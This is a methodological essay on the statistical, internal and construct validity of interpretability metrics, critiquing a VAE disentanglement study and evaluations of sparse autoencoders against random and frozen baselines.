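Roy and colleagues retrained their networks with three seeds per dataset and compared the five types of VAE two at a time. For each comparison, they paired the networks that shared a dataset and a seed, which gave 15 pairs, and applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

The test starts from the difference in score within each pair. The researcher ranks the 15 differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the pairs that favour each type. If the two types were equally good, each difference would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and all 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patterns of winners would be equally likely. Only two patterns are clean sweeps, one for each type. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore

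2 ÷ 2¹⁵ = 0.000061

Ten pairings of VAE types and five metrics make 50 tests. If all 50 were independent and there were no real differences, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Roy and colleagues used the Holm–Šídák correction to prevent this. It replaces the smallest p-value with the probability of getting at least one that small in 50 tries:

1 − (1 − 0.000061)⁵⁰ = 0.003

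They report exactly this value for seven of their eleven significant differences, all seven in CES. In each, one type must have beaten the other in all 15 pairs.

The calculation is correct only if the 15 coin tosses are independent, and they are not. If β = 4 shuts down the latents of a VAE on the Adult census data, it will probably do so with every seed. Three wins on Adult are then closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Statisticians call this pseudoreplication. To draw a conclusion about datasets in general, a researcher would average over the seeds and keep one difference per dataset. That leaves five coin tosses, and the smallest possible p-value is

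2 ÷ 2⁵ = 0.0625

No result could have reached a p-value of 0.05, even before correction for multiple tests. For the four tables without dSprites, the minimum p-value is 0.125. A study with this design cannot use this test to show that one type of VAE is better than another for tables in general, however consistent its results are.

Pooling the seeds is valid only for claims about these five datasets. If the claim is that retraining on the same data with the same settings would give the same ordering, only the seed varies randomly, so each pair is an independent trial. The seven clean sweeps are good evidence for such claims.

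Roy and colleagues concede that a pooled test gives a single answer for five datasets that may behave differently. On Modularity, their measure of how far each latent responds to a single feature group, the standard VAE scored higher than the β-VAE on dSprites but lower on tables. Differences in opposite directions offset each other in a pooled test, and they found no significant differences in Modularity. On dSprites alone, the gap between these two types is about six times its standard error for Modularity and about seven times for CES, so Modularity separated them nearly as well. This is one comparison picked out after seeing the results, but it casts doubt on the conclusion that CES is much better at telling types of VAE apart.

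Roy and colleagues also argue that differences in CES are not just differences in reconstruction quality, because they persist on dSprites, where all five types reconstruct about equally well. In support, they attribute the nine significant CES results to dSprites, but those results come from the pooled tests. dSprites alone supplies three pairs per comparison, so the smallest possible p-value is 2 ÷ 2³ = 0.25.

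### Low power and missing differences

After correcting for 50 tests, a comparison of 15 pairs could be significant only if the pairs going the wrong way accounted for 7 or less of the ranks' total of 120. A single such pair was enough to prevent significance if its difference was larger than the seven smallest. A test this strict has low power, meaning that it will often miss real differences, so the lack of significant results for Modularity is not evidence that the five types are equally modular.

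Roy and colleagues report inconsistent results for feature-group disentanglement (FGD), a metric that gives more weight than Modularity does to the latents that respond most. They write that Modularity, FGD and a third metric, MIG, produced no significant results in 21 comparisons, but their table of significant differences includes one for FGD, between the β-TC-VAE and DIP-VAE-II, with a corrected p-value of 0.025. The table is probably right, because they report eleven significant differences throughout, and there would be only ten without that row. The count of 21 comparisons is also inconsistent with three metrics and ten pairings, which make 30.

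### One correlation, 75 networks

The recommendation to choose a VAE by its specificity rests on a correlation of r = 0.46 between specificity and AUC across the 75 networks. Roy and colleagues tested 20 correlations, pairing each of five metrics with each of four outcomes, and did not correct for multiple testing. Seven had p-values below 0.05, and three of those, including the one between specificity and AUC, survive a standard correction.

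The number of independent observations is a bigger problem. The usual 95% interval for a correlation comes from Fisher's transformation, z = ½ log((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3). For r = 0.46, z is 0.497. The researcher adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and converts the results back into correlations.

| Independent observations | Standard error of z | 95% interval for r |
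|---|---|---|
| 75 networks | 0.118 | 0.26 to 0.62 |
| 5 datasets | 0.707 | −0.71 to 0.95 |

The correlation would clearly be positive if the 75 networks were independent, but if only the five datasets were, it could be anywhere from strongly negative to almost perfect. The actual uncertainty is between these two cases and depends on how much of the correlation comes from differences between datasets. Specificity seems to vary a lot between datasets. On dSprites, its standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.002 for any type of VAE, while for the four tables combined it was at least 0.021. AUC also depends on the dataset, because some labels are easier to predict than others. If specificity is higher on the datasets with easy labels, specificity and AUC will correlate across the 75 networks even if specificity is useless for choosing between VAEs on any one table. Someone choosing a VAE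 has a single table to work with, so they need the correlation within each dataset, which Roy and colleagues do not report.

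## Internal validity: what produced the score

Researchers who report an interpretability score usually imply a cause for it. For example, they often take an SAE's high autointerpretability score to mean that the language model learned meaningful features in training and that the SAE learned to pick them out. Researchers who compare methods also imply that their own method raised the score. But something else in the pipeline could produce a high score that is stable from run to run, even if none of these explanations is true.

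To test whether training produced a score, researchers apply the same scoring method to a null control, which is a random or untrained network. If the trained network scores 0.90 and the null control scores 0.87, training raised the score by only 0.03, and the remaining 0.87 needs another explanation.

### What a null control leaves in place

Most null controls randomise only part of the system, and their results are easy to misread without knowing which part.

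| Control | What is random | What is not random |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | All the language model's weights, at their starting values | The text, the architecture, the SAE's training |
| Re-randomised model | All the weights, redrawn with the mean and variance of the trained ones | As above, plus the scale of the weights |
| Re-randomised model with trained embeddings | All the weights except the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output | As above, plus the embeddings |
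| Noise input | The input vector for each token, redrawn every time the token occurs | The trained language model, the SAE's training |
| Frozen decoder | The direction of each SAE latent | The trained language model, the SAE's encoder |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The starting direction of each latent, which can then turn by at most 37 degrees | As above, plus the small turn |
| Frozen encoder | The weights that determine which inputs activate each latent | The trained language model, the activation thresholds, the decoder |

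Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that randomising the language model and randomising the SAE test different explanations for a good score. If an SAE scores well on a random language model, the score doesn't depend on what the language model learned. If an SAE with a frozen part scores well on a trained language model, the score doesn't depend on the SAE having learned that part.

A control can also change more than the factor being tested. For tests on synthetic data, Chanin made two SAEs with random weights and tuned the threshold of one so that about 25 latents were active at a time, as in the trained SAE. Without that adjustment, a low score for a random SAE might only reflect a different number of active latents.

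### Random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used the controls that randomise the language model or its input. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. Llama-3.1-70B described 100 latents sampled from each SAE, then did the fuzzing task, in which it checked marked tokens against the description. The score was the AUC on this task, where guessing gives 0.5.

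For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained and randomised versions had overlapping results, while the noise-input control stayed near 0.5. The detection task gave similar results. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in small models, where the randomised versions scored relatively low. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues (2023), cited by Heap and colleagues, that autointerpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues used several seeds only for the smallest model, so for the larger ones the overlap rules out a big difference but not a modest one.

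The noise-input control is informative because it keeps the trained weights. The trained model scores at chance on noise, while a model with random weights scores well on ordinary text. The score therefore seems to depend on each token having a consistent vector, and trained weights are neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. However, the trained model's training data contained no such noise, so its layers may not behave normally.

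One reply is that a random network still carries real structure from the text. Any passage contains only a few of the many possible words and topics. Suppose that the vector entering a layer is x = Dz, where z is a mostly zero list of what is present and D gives each item a direction. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the output is

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same, so an SAE may be able to recover z from the output. Heap and colleagues make this argument. They also passed artificial data through small random networks and found that the networks may add structure, because SAEs could reconstruct the outputs almost as sparsely when the inputs were pure noise as when the inputs had a sparse structure. They leave open which of these effects explains the Pythia results.

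This reply is a defense of the SAE, which may be describing a random network correctly, but not of the claim that the features came from the language model's training.

Another reply is that similar averages can hide different features, and Heap and colleagues provide evidence for this. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens, using the entropy of its share of activity on each token. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero. One latent from a randomised model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Entropy was generally lower in the randomised models than in the trained ones, where it rose from layer to layer. In the randomised 6.9-billion-parameter models, latents with a wider spread tended to score worse, but the trained model also had latents that responded to many different tokens and still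 matched their descriptions. Training had therefore changed the features, with little effect on the average fuzzing score.

Entropy is only a rough guide to how abstract a feature is. The noise-input control had consistently high entropy because its latents did not track any particular token. Heap and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones.

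Researchers also questioned the scoring pipeline. In the LessWrong thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, a commenter summarises Twitter replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others as accepting the results but attributing them partly to the autointerpretability pipeline. This account is second-hand, but one of Heap and colleagues' own checks also suggests a problem with the pipeline. On Pythia-1B, they reduced the number of SAE latents from 64 times the number of activation dimensions to twice that number, and the number of active latents from 32 to four. Reconstruction became clearly worse, but the autointerpretability scores stayed similar. The scores did fall sharply in the later layers when they used one million training tokens instead of a billion.

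The result can also depend on the measure. Karvonen and colleagues (2024), cited by Heap and colleagues, found that SAEs extracted meaningful structure from chess games much better with trained models than with random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess is the exception because its useful concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way most words are.

### SAEs with frozen parts

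In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and froze parts of the SAE. Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. The partly frozen SAEs scored 0.87 for autointerpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The editing test, RAVEL, aims to change one fact about a city and no others. They also tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features, and they conclude that good scores on these metrics do not establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

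The probing and editing figures come from different baselines. This table gives averages over three seeds for one SAE design, BatchTopK, with about 160 latents active at a time.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
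| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE on single-latent probing but is well behind on editing. The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on editing but is 0.06 behind on probing. No baseline keeps up with the trained SAE on both metrics, so picking the best baseline for each metric makes the frozen SAEs look stronger than any one of them is.

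Each frozen baseline also still has one trained half. Freezing the decoder leaves an encoder with about 170 million weights (73,728 × 2,304) to train. Autointerpretability and probing scores depend on when latents are active, which the encoder determines, so freezing the decoder is a weak control for them. Freezing the encoder is a better control. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for autointerpretability, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90, so learning the encoder clearly matters for that score.

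The frozen encoder's result casts more doubt on the probing metric. Its single-latent accuracy of 0.638 is more than 60% of the way from guessing (0.5) to the trained SAE's 0.721. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents. The test picks the latent that best separates the positive and negative examples, and among tens of thousands of random activity patterns, some will match a concept by chance.

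A soft-frozen decoder can still move its directions substantially toward features. Korznikov and colleagues require each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. They calculate that the probability of a given feature lying that close to any of the starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and conclude that the SAE scores well without learning meaningful directions. But the calculation rules out only a close match. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its start and still reach 0.6 with a feature orthogonal to that start. That is a substantial match, since two unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

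Their results suggest that this partial learning helps with editing but not much with probing. When they raised the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and 0.68. It was 0.56 when the decoder was completely frozen at directions drawn in the same way. Probing accuracy had no such trend across these four settings (0.66, 0.64, 0.64 and 0.67).

On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, trained and frozen SAEs all had editing scores between 0.48 and 0.53. The score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first and 1 on the second, which averages 0.5. One frozen SAE on Llama had an explained variance of zero and probing accuracy at chance, and it still scored 0.485. In these settings the frozen SAEs match the trained ones mainly because hardly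 any of the edits worked.

Korznikov and colleagues ran significance tests across both models and two SAE designs. Without correction for multiple tests, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. None of the 20 significant editing results involved the soft-frozen decoder, so the case for a match with the trained SAE is strongest for that decoder on editing. The headline probing gap of 0.03 could be noise or a real difference, since it is slightly below 0.035, the smallest difference that Chanin found reliable between single runs of this test on an SAE for the same layer.

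Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design and interpreting the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately for each metric.

### Effect strength and reconstruction error

Roy and colleagues included no untrained networks in their study of VAEs. They make causal claims about differences between types of VAE, and the main threat is that another property of the networks explains those differences. Causal Effect Strength (CES), the average change in the output when a latent moves through its range, correlated at −0.886 with reconstruction error across the 75 networks, so networks that reconstructed badly also tended to have latents with weaker effects on the output. CES might therefore be little more than another measure of reconstruction quality.

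A simple case shows why the two go together. Suppose that the decoder is linear, so that output column j is a constant plus the sum of W_jd × (latent d), where W_jd is a fixed weight. Let σ_d be the spread of latent d across the dataset. CES moves the latent from −3σ_d to 3σ_d, and the average distance from the centre of that range is about 1.5σ_d, so

CES(d) ≈ 1.5 × average over j of |W_jd × σ_d|

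Now suppose that each column has a variance of 1, that the latents are uncorrelated and that the decoder is the best linear fit to the data. The reconstruction error is then whatever variance the latents fail to explain:

error = 1 − average over j of Σ_d (W_jd × σ_d)²

The formulas for CES and the error contain the same products of decoder weight and latent spread. If only one latent is in use and its product is 0.8 for every column, its CES is 1.2 and the error is 0.36. Halving the product lowers CES to 0.6 and raises the error to 0.84, and at a product of zero, CES is 0 and the error is 1. The latent could represent the same thing throughout. Real decoders are not linear, and VAEs train on noisy latents, so the relation is looser in practice, but the definitions build in some negative correlation between CES and the error.

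CES and reconstruction error are not interchangeable, though, because CES adds up the products and the error adds up their squares. Four latents with products of 0.4 explain as much variance as one latent with a product of 0.8, since 4 × 0.16 = 0.64, but their combined CES is 1.6, twice the single latent's. At a given level of reconstruction, CES is higher when the explained variance is spread across more latents.

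### Confounder or mediator

Roy and colleagues consider whether this correlation is a confound and argue that it is not. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, which makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. A mediator is affected by the cause and in turn affects the outcome. Researchers should adjust for a confounder, but adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect they want to measure.

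In their account, a strong KL penalty limits how much information the latents carry, which makes reconstruction poor, and poor reconstruction lowers CES. Reconstruction would then mediate the penalty's effect on CES.

They are right that reconstruction quality isn't a confounder in comparisons between types of VAE. They assigned the type before training and trained every type on every dataset, so reconstruction quality could not have influenced which type a network was. The early steps in the causal chain are also sound, since the KL penalty discourages the latents from carrying information and a decoder cannot reconstruct what the latents leave out. On the four tables, the β-VAE's error was between 2.0 and 2.7 times the standard VAE's.

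Poor reconstruction does not in itself lower CES, so this step in the argument is weak. Adding 1 to every number that the decoder outputs would make reconstruction much worse but leave CES unchanged, because CES compares one decoder output with another and the added constant cancels. It is more accurate to say that the penalty causes both the poor reconstruction and the low CES by shrinking the products of weight and spread.

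The claim that β = 4 weakened the latents still holds after this correction. But the β-VAE's poor reconstruction and low CES are not independent pieces of evidence for it, and a low CES does not show how the remaining information is arranged.

Roy and colleagues offer three observations to show that CES measures more than reconstruction. On Credit Default, the standard VAE, FactorVAE and DIP-VAE-II had similar reconstruction errors (0.246, 0.247 and 0.259) but CES values of 0.160, 0.157 and 0.183. DIP-VAE-II had the highest CES despite reconstructing slightly worse, as the linear case predicts if it spreads information over more latents. They give a similar explanation. The evidence is limited to one type of VAE on one dataset, and they report no variation between seeds for these CES values.

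They also argue that CES differs between types on dSprites, where reconstruction is about equally good. The significance tests they cite pooled all five datasets, so the dSprites averages are more useful.

| Type of VAE | Reconstruction error, dSprites | CES, dSprites |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.245 | 0.156 |
| Standard | 0.246 | 0.168 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.254 | 0.168 |
| β-VAE | 0.260 | 0.133 |
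| β-TC-VAE | 0.271 | 0.124 |

The two types with the largest errors also have the lowest CES, and the correlation across the five averages is −0.85. Five points are too few to estimate a correlation well, but nothing in them suggests that the association disappears on dSprites. But the error rises by only 11% from the best type to the worst, while CES differs by 26%, so reconstruction may not explain all of the difference.

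Three of the five types have mean squared errors above 0.25, which is puzzling because Roy and colleagues say they used the pixel values of 0 and 1 unchanged. The variance of such a pixel is at most 0.25, so a decoder that always returned the average picture would have an error of 0.25 or less. In practice its error would be much lower, because most pixels are nearly always black. Either the researchers rescaled the pixels or the error without saying so, or the networks reconstruct dSprites equally badly, which would make dSprites a poor dataset for showing that CES is independent of reconstruction.

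They also observe that the order of the types by CES stays the same after they remove the part of CES that reconstruction error predicts, although the differences shrink. They give no figures for this. It is some evidence that CES contains information beyond reconstruction error, but it cannot show that reconstruction is a mediator. Adjusting for a mediator involves the same calculation as adjusting for a confounder, and either could shrink the differences without changing the order.

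Confounding is a more serious problem for comparisons between tables and dSprites, because the researchers could not assign a dataset its type. The networks for dSprites had hidden layers twice as wide, and their decoders had to produce 4,096 outputs from ten latents, instead of 11 to about 100. Roy and colleagues call CES comparisons across the two kinds of data "unconditionally valid" because CES doesn't use feature groups. But CES depends on the units of the output, so doubling every value in a dataset, along with the decoder's outputs, doubles CES.

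If the pixels really were 0 and 1, each would have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, while the numerical columns in the tables have a standard deviation of 1. That difference would tend to lower CES on dSprites, but CES was higher there, so this threat would not explain the result. The differences between tables are harder to dismiss. The standard VAE's CES was 0.078 on Adult, 0.173 on Wine Quality and 0.168 on dSprites, so something other than the distinction between tables and images must account for much of that range.

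### Unequal tuning

A comparison between methods can also be unfair because the researcher found a good setting for one method and not for another. Roy and colleagues used a single setting for each type of VAE. Since a β-VAE with β = 1 is a standard VAE, their comparison between these two types is a comparison between two values of β. They interpret the order of all five types by CES as reflecting increasing constraint on the latents. If that is correct, weaker or stronger penalties could change the order. They suggest repeating the β-VAE runs with β at 1.5, 2, 4 and 8.

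In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) measured how much of the variation in disentanglement scores they could predict from the choices a researcher makes. They trained 12,600 networks, using six types of VAE on seven image datasets, with six penalty strengths for each type and 50 seeds for each strength. They kept the architecture, optimiser and batch size the same throughout.

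"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" found that the training objective alone explained 37% of the variance in scores on average. Adding the penalty strength raised this to 59%, and the paper attributes the remaining 41% to the seed. The seed and penalty strength together therefore mattered more than the objective, which papers usually credit for the result. A good run with a poor penalty strength often scored higher than a bad run with a good one. These shares depend on the range of strengths tested, and a narrower range would have made strength look less important. Even so, the objective explained more variance than penalty strength added.

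Locatello and colleagues also tested whether researchers could choose settings on one dataset and reuse them on another. They picked the setting with the best score for a single seed, then compared a new network using that setting with a randomly chosen network. On the same dataset and metric, the chosen setting did at least as well in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the metric also changed, close to the 50% expected from chance.

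Comparisons involving SAEs have the same problem. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test of methods for making a language model answer in a chosen language. Editing the model's activations directly scored 84.5, while editing them through an SAE scored 42.3. But the direct edits were made at layer 20 and the SAE edits at layer 25, and these layers were selected from different sets of candidates. The result favours the direct method as a whole but cannot show how much of the 42-point gap came from the SAE.

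Giving every method the same tuning budget would help, but disentanglement researchers also need a sound way to choose settings. Locatello and colleagues argue against choosing them by disentanglement score, because calculating it requires the true factors, which these methods are supposed to do without. They also found no consistent relation between disentanglement and measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error. A researcher can still avoid the choice by training each method at several regularization strengths and reporting all the results. If one method scores higher than another at every level of reconstruction error, neither a lucky setting nor better reconstruction is likely to explain the difference.

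## Construct validity: whether the score measures interpretability

A training method can reliably raise an interpretability score in a fair comparison without making anything more interpretable. Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures the property it is named for. It is hard to establish here because researchers use "interpretable" for several properties, and a latent can have one without the others.

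### Four meanings of "interpretable"

| Meaning | Typical test | What a latent could still lack |
|---|---|---|
| People can understand the latent | A person picks out the one passage that doesn't activate it | A short description that captures the pattern |
| The latent matches a known factor | The researcher compares it with labels or with features built into the data | A meaning that anyone could name |
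| A language model can predict the latent from a description | Autointerpretability score | Any influence on the model's output |
| The latent is useful for control or detection | Steering or probing | A coherent set of passages that activate it |

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adopt the first meaning. They call a latent interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell which passages activate it, even if no one can put that meaning into words. They object that autointerpretability scores depend on the explainer as well as the latent. If the explainer describes a clear pattern poorly, the latent gets a low score.

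A single latent can be interpretable in some of these senses but not others. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a latent for words starting with S that stays inactive on "short" and "small" because more specific latents have taken over those words. People would understand it easily, and the description "words starting with S" would predict most of its activity. But the latent doesn't match the factor, and anyone who used it to detect words starting with S would miss some.

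Claims about a whole SAE need more evidence than a good average score across its latents. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, set out five requirements: each latent has one meaning, no two latents duplicate each other, the set covers all the concepts that matter, no latent goes unused, and few are active at once. Only the first concerns individual latents, so an average autointerpretability score does not show whether latents are duplicated or important concepts are missing.

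A plain average also counts every latent equally, although some are much more active than others. Zhang and Wang gave a language model a description and asked it to rank three passages by how strongly they activate the latent. Guessing gets the order right one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the quarter of latents with the largest share of total activation scored 61.8%, against 64.1% for the rest. The average therefore slightly overstates how well people can describe the most active latents.

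### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence and anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that when no single criterion defines a concept, researchers have to state how it should relate to other things and then check whether the scores show those relationships. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned this into a procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). The procedure requires convergent evidence that different methods of measuring one concept agree, and discriminant evidence that a measure is unaffected by things it isn't meant to measure.

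Campbell and Fiske recommended measuring at least two concepts by at least two methods, because a shared method can make measures agree even when the concepts differ. Suppose people and a language model each rate latents for clarity and importance. If the model's clarity ratings correlate at 0.8 with its importance ratings but at only 0.4 with people's clarity ratings, they reflect the model's general rating tendencies more than clarity.

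Disagreement can mislead too, because noise weakens correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Two measures of exactly the same concept with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7 would correlate at only √0.35, or about 0.59. Many scores for individual latents are even less reliable, so a low correlation between two of them is weak evidence that they measure different things.

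Paulo and Belrose compared five scores on the same 56 latents. In their main test, intruder detection, the task is to find the only one of five passages that doesn't activate the latent. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. This table gives the correlation of each automated score with people's accuracy at it.

| Automated score | Uses a written description? | Correlation with human intruder detection |
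|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection by a language model | No | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | Yes | 0.69 |
| Detection | Yes | 0.50 |
| Similarity of passages according to a small embedding model | No | 0.48 |

This is reasonable convergent evidence, and it is strongest where the model does the same task as the people. Detection agreed better with fuzzing (0.71) than with people (0.50), perhaps because detection and fuzzing both depend on the quality of the same descriptions. But Paulo and Belrose intended all five scores to measure interpretability, so the comparison provides no discriminant evidence. If latents that respond to a single word are easy on every test, all five scores would correlate even if they measured little more than whether a latent responds to a single word.

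Metrics also agree less when the SAEs being ranked are similar. Chanin compared how various metrics rank the same SAEs. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for four SAEs with very different designs, but only 0.08 for four variants of the Matryoshka SAE. Among those variants, probing with one latent correlated at −0.4 with probing with ten. Noise could explain much of this disagreement, since the variants differed so little. Whatever the cause, when a researcher compares similar designs, the choice of metric largely determines which one ranks first.

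### Three disentanglement scores in the example study

Roy and colleagues report three scores that are all supposed to reflect disentanglement, so we can test whether they converge. Modularity and feature-group disentanglement (FGD) both measure how much each latent responds to a single feature group. For the mutual information gap (MIG), the researcher instead takes each factor, finds the two latents that carry the most information about it, subtracts the lower amount from the higher, and divides the difference by the factor's entropy.

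These are the averages over the five types of VAE.

| Score | Tables | dSprites | dSprites relative to tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity | 0.092 | 0.125 | 36% higher |
| FGD | 0.136 | 0.144 | 6% higher |
| MIG | 0.080 | 0.067 | 15% lower |

Whether VAEs disentangle images better than tables therefore depends on the score. However, the MIG result depends on one type of VAE. The standard VAE averaged 0.146 on tables, far above any other type, and without it the MIG average would be higher on dSprites (0.071) than on tables (0.063). MIG also requires labelled factors, and Roy and colleagues do not explain what they used instead for the tables.

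The scores also rank the types of VAE differently. This table gives the rank correlations between the scores, calculated from the averages for the five types.

| Pair of scores | Tables | dSprites |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity and FGD | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Modularity and MIG | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| FGD and MIG | 0.1 | −0.3 |

Modularity and FGD differ only in how they weight the latents, so their close agreement is not convergent evidence in Campbell and Fiske's sense. MIG uses a different method, and it doesn't agree with either of them. Correlations based on five types are very imprecise, so the negative values may be due to chance, but nothing here suggests that the three scores measure the same concept.

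On dSprites, the β-VAE has the highest MIG of the five types (0.099) and the lowest Modularity (0.087). Roy and colleagues tell practitioners that the β-VAE achieves the best disentanglement on dSprites. This is true of MIG but not of the two scores they define.

These scores can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose two latents both track horizontal position perfectly and respond to nothing else. Each latent has a concentration of 1, the maximum, but MIG for horizontal position is 0 because the two latents carry equal amounts of information about it. Modularity measures whether each latent tracks only one factor, while MIG measures whether each factor is captured mainly by one latent, so calling both "disentanglement" conflates two properties.

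### Whether the score depends on the description

An autointerpretability score is supposed to measure how well a description fits a latent. The score should therefore drop sharply when the researcher substitutes another latent's description, and nobody should be able to get a high score without reading the description.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested this on stored fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE latents. Each passage has marked tokens for the judge to check. In passages where the latent is active, the scoring code marks only the tokens with at least 30% of the passage's peak activity. In each inactive passage, it marks as many tokens as the average number of active tokens in the active passages, rounded up. Many active tokens fall below the 30% threshold, so inactive passages get more marks on average (3.6 versus 1.9).

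Counting marks is then enough to tell active passages from inactive ones. For 500 latents from GPT-2 small, the rule "answer no if there are exactly n marks" had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on active and inactive passages) of 0.969. The language models that had judged the same latents scored 0.838. The rule requires knowing n, but a version that uses only the unlabelled marks scored 0.902 on 500 new latents, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On a small set of Gemma latents, the comparison between this version and the language models was inconclusive.

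This shows that a judge could score well without the description, but not that the judges did. To find out, Chen rebuilt the passages so that active and inactive ones had the same distribution of marks. The counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, but the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B, one of the original judges, changed by only 0.001. The flaw therefore doesn't seem to have inflated this judge's scores.

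Chen also tested the effect of wrong descriptions, using as the judge Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. On new passages for 49 latents, Jev's predictions correlated with the true activity at 0.331 when it had the right descriptions and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled them between latents. This is good discriminant evidence for this judge on these passages. Chen concludes that little can be learned about a description from the level of a score on the stored data, but does not claim that published rankings are wrong.

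Shuffled descriptions are easy to reject because they are usually wrong about everything. Zhang and Wang tested a subtler error on 80 synthetic features, using false descriptions that correctly identified which inputs activate the feature but swapped the strong activations with the medium ones. Their own ranking test scored the true description higher for all 80 features. A test that predicts activation strength in fixed steps did so for 67, and tests that only check whether the feature is active did so for at most 22.

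The ranking test had an advantage because Zhang and Wang designed it to detect differences in how strongly a latent activates, which a yes-or-no test ignores by design. Ignoring strength is a defect only if the researcher counts strength as part of understanding a latent, as they would if the latent's weak activity meant something different from its strong activity.

### Tests against known features

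Researchers can check a score against the truth by using synthetic data. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity, on artificial activations that combine 16,384 known features, each with its own direction. Each SAE had 4,096 latents. Chanin measured the SAEs' true quality in two ways. Direction match pairs each latent with a true feature and averages the cosine similarities between their directions. Firing match measures whether latents are active exactly when the corresponding features are.

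Chanin then calculated three of the SAEBench scores on the same SAEs. Each SAE had only 4,096 latents, so it could be expected to learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. The rarer features provided a control, since a good score on features that the SAE doesn't represent is not evidence of quality. The table gives the rank correlations between these scores and true quality.

| Score | Latents used | Direction match | Firing match |
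|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for combinations of frequent features | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Control: probing for combinations of rare features | 16 | −0.22 | −0.53 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), frequent features | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| Control: TPP, rare features | 10 | 0.42 | −0.03 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Probing fits the pattern Campbell and Fiske looked for, with a high correlation where one is expected and none elsewhere. It can identify a bad SAE but has trouble separating good ones, because their scores cluster near the top of the scale. For single features, nearly every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 with 16 latents, although direction match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

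TPP does badly on both counts. At its standard setting of 10 latents, it is uncorrelated with direction match and strongly negatively correlated with firing match. Its correlation with direction match is better on the rare features, where it should not be.

At SCR's standard setting of 10 latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features, though SCR otherwise looks acceptable at that setting. This may be because switching off one latent in a perfect SAE is enough to remove an unwanted feature, but the test switches off ten, and the other nine may hold information that the probe needs. This would also help explain why the correlation turns negative when the test switches off 500.

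Korznikov and colleagues used synthetic data to test reconstruction, which SAEs are trained to improve. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real language models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every input, recovered 43%.

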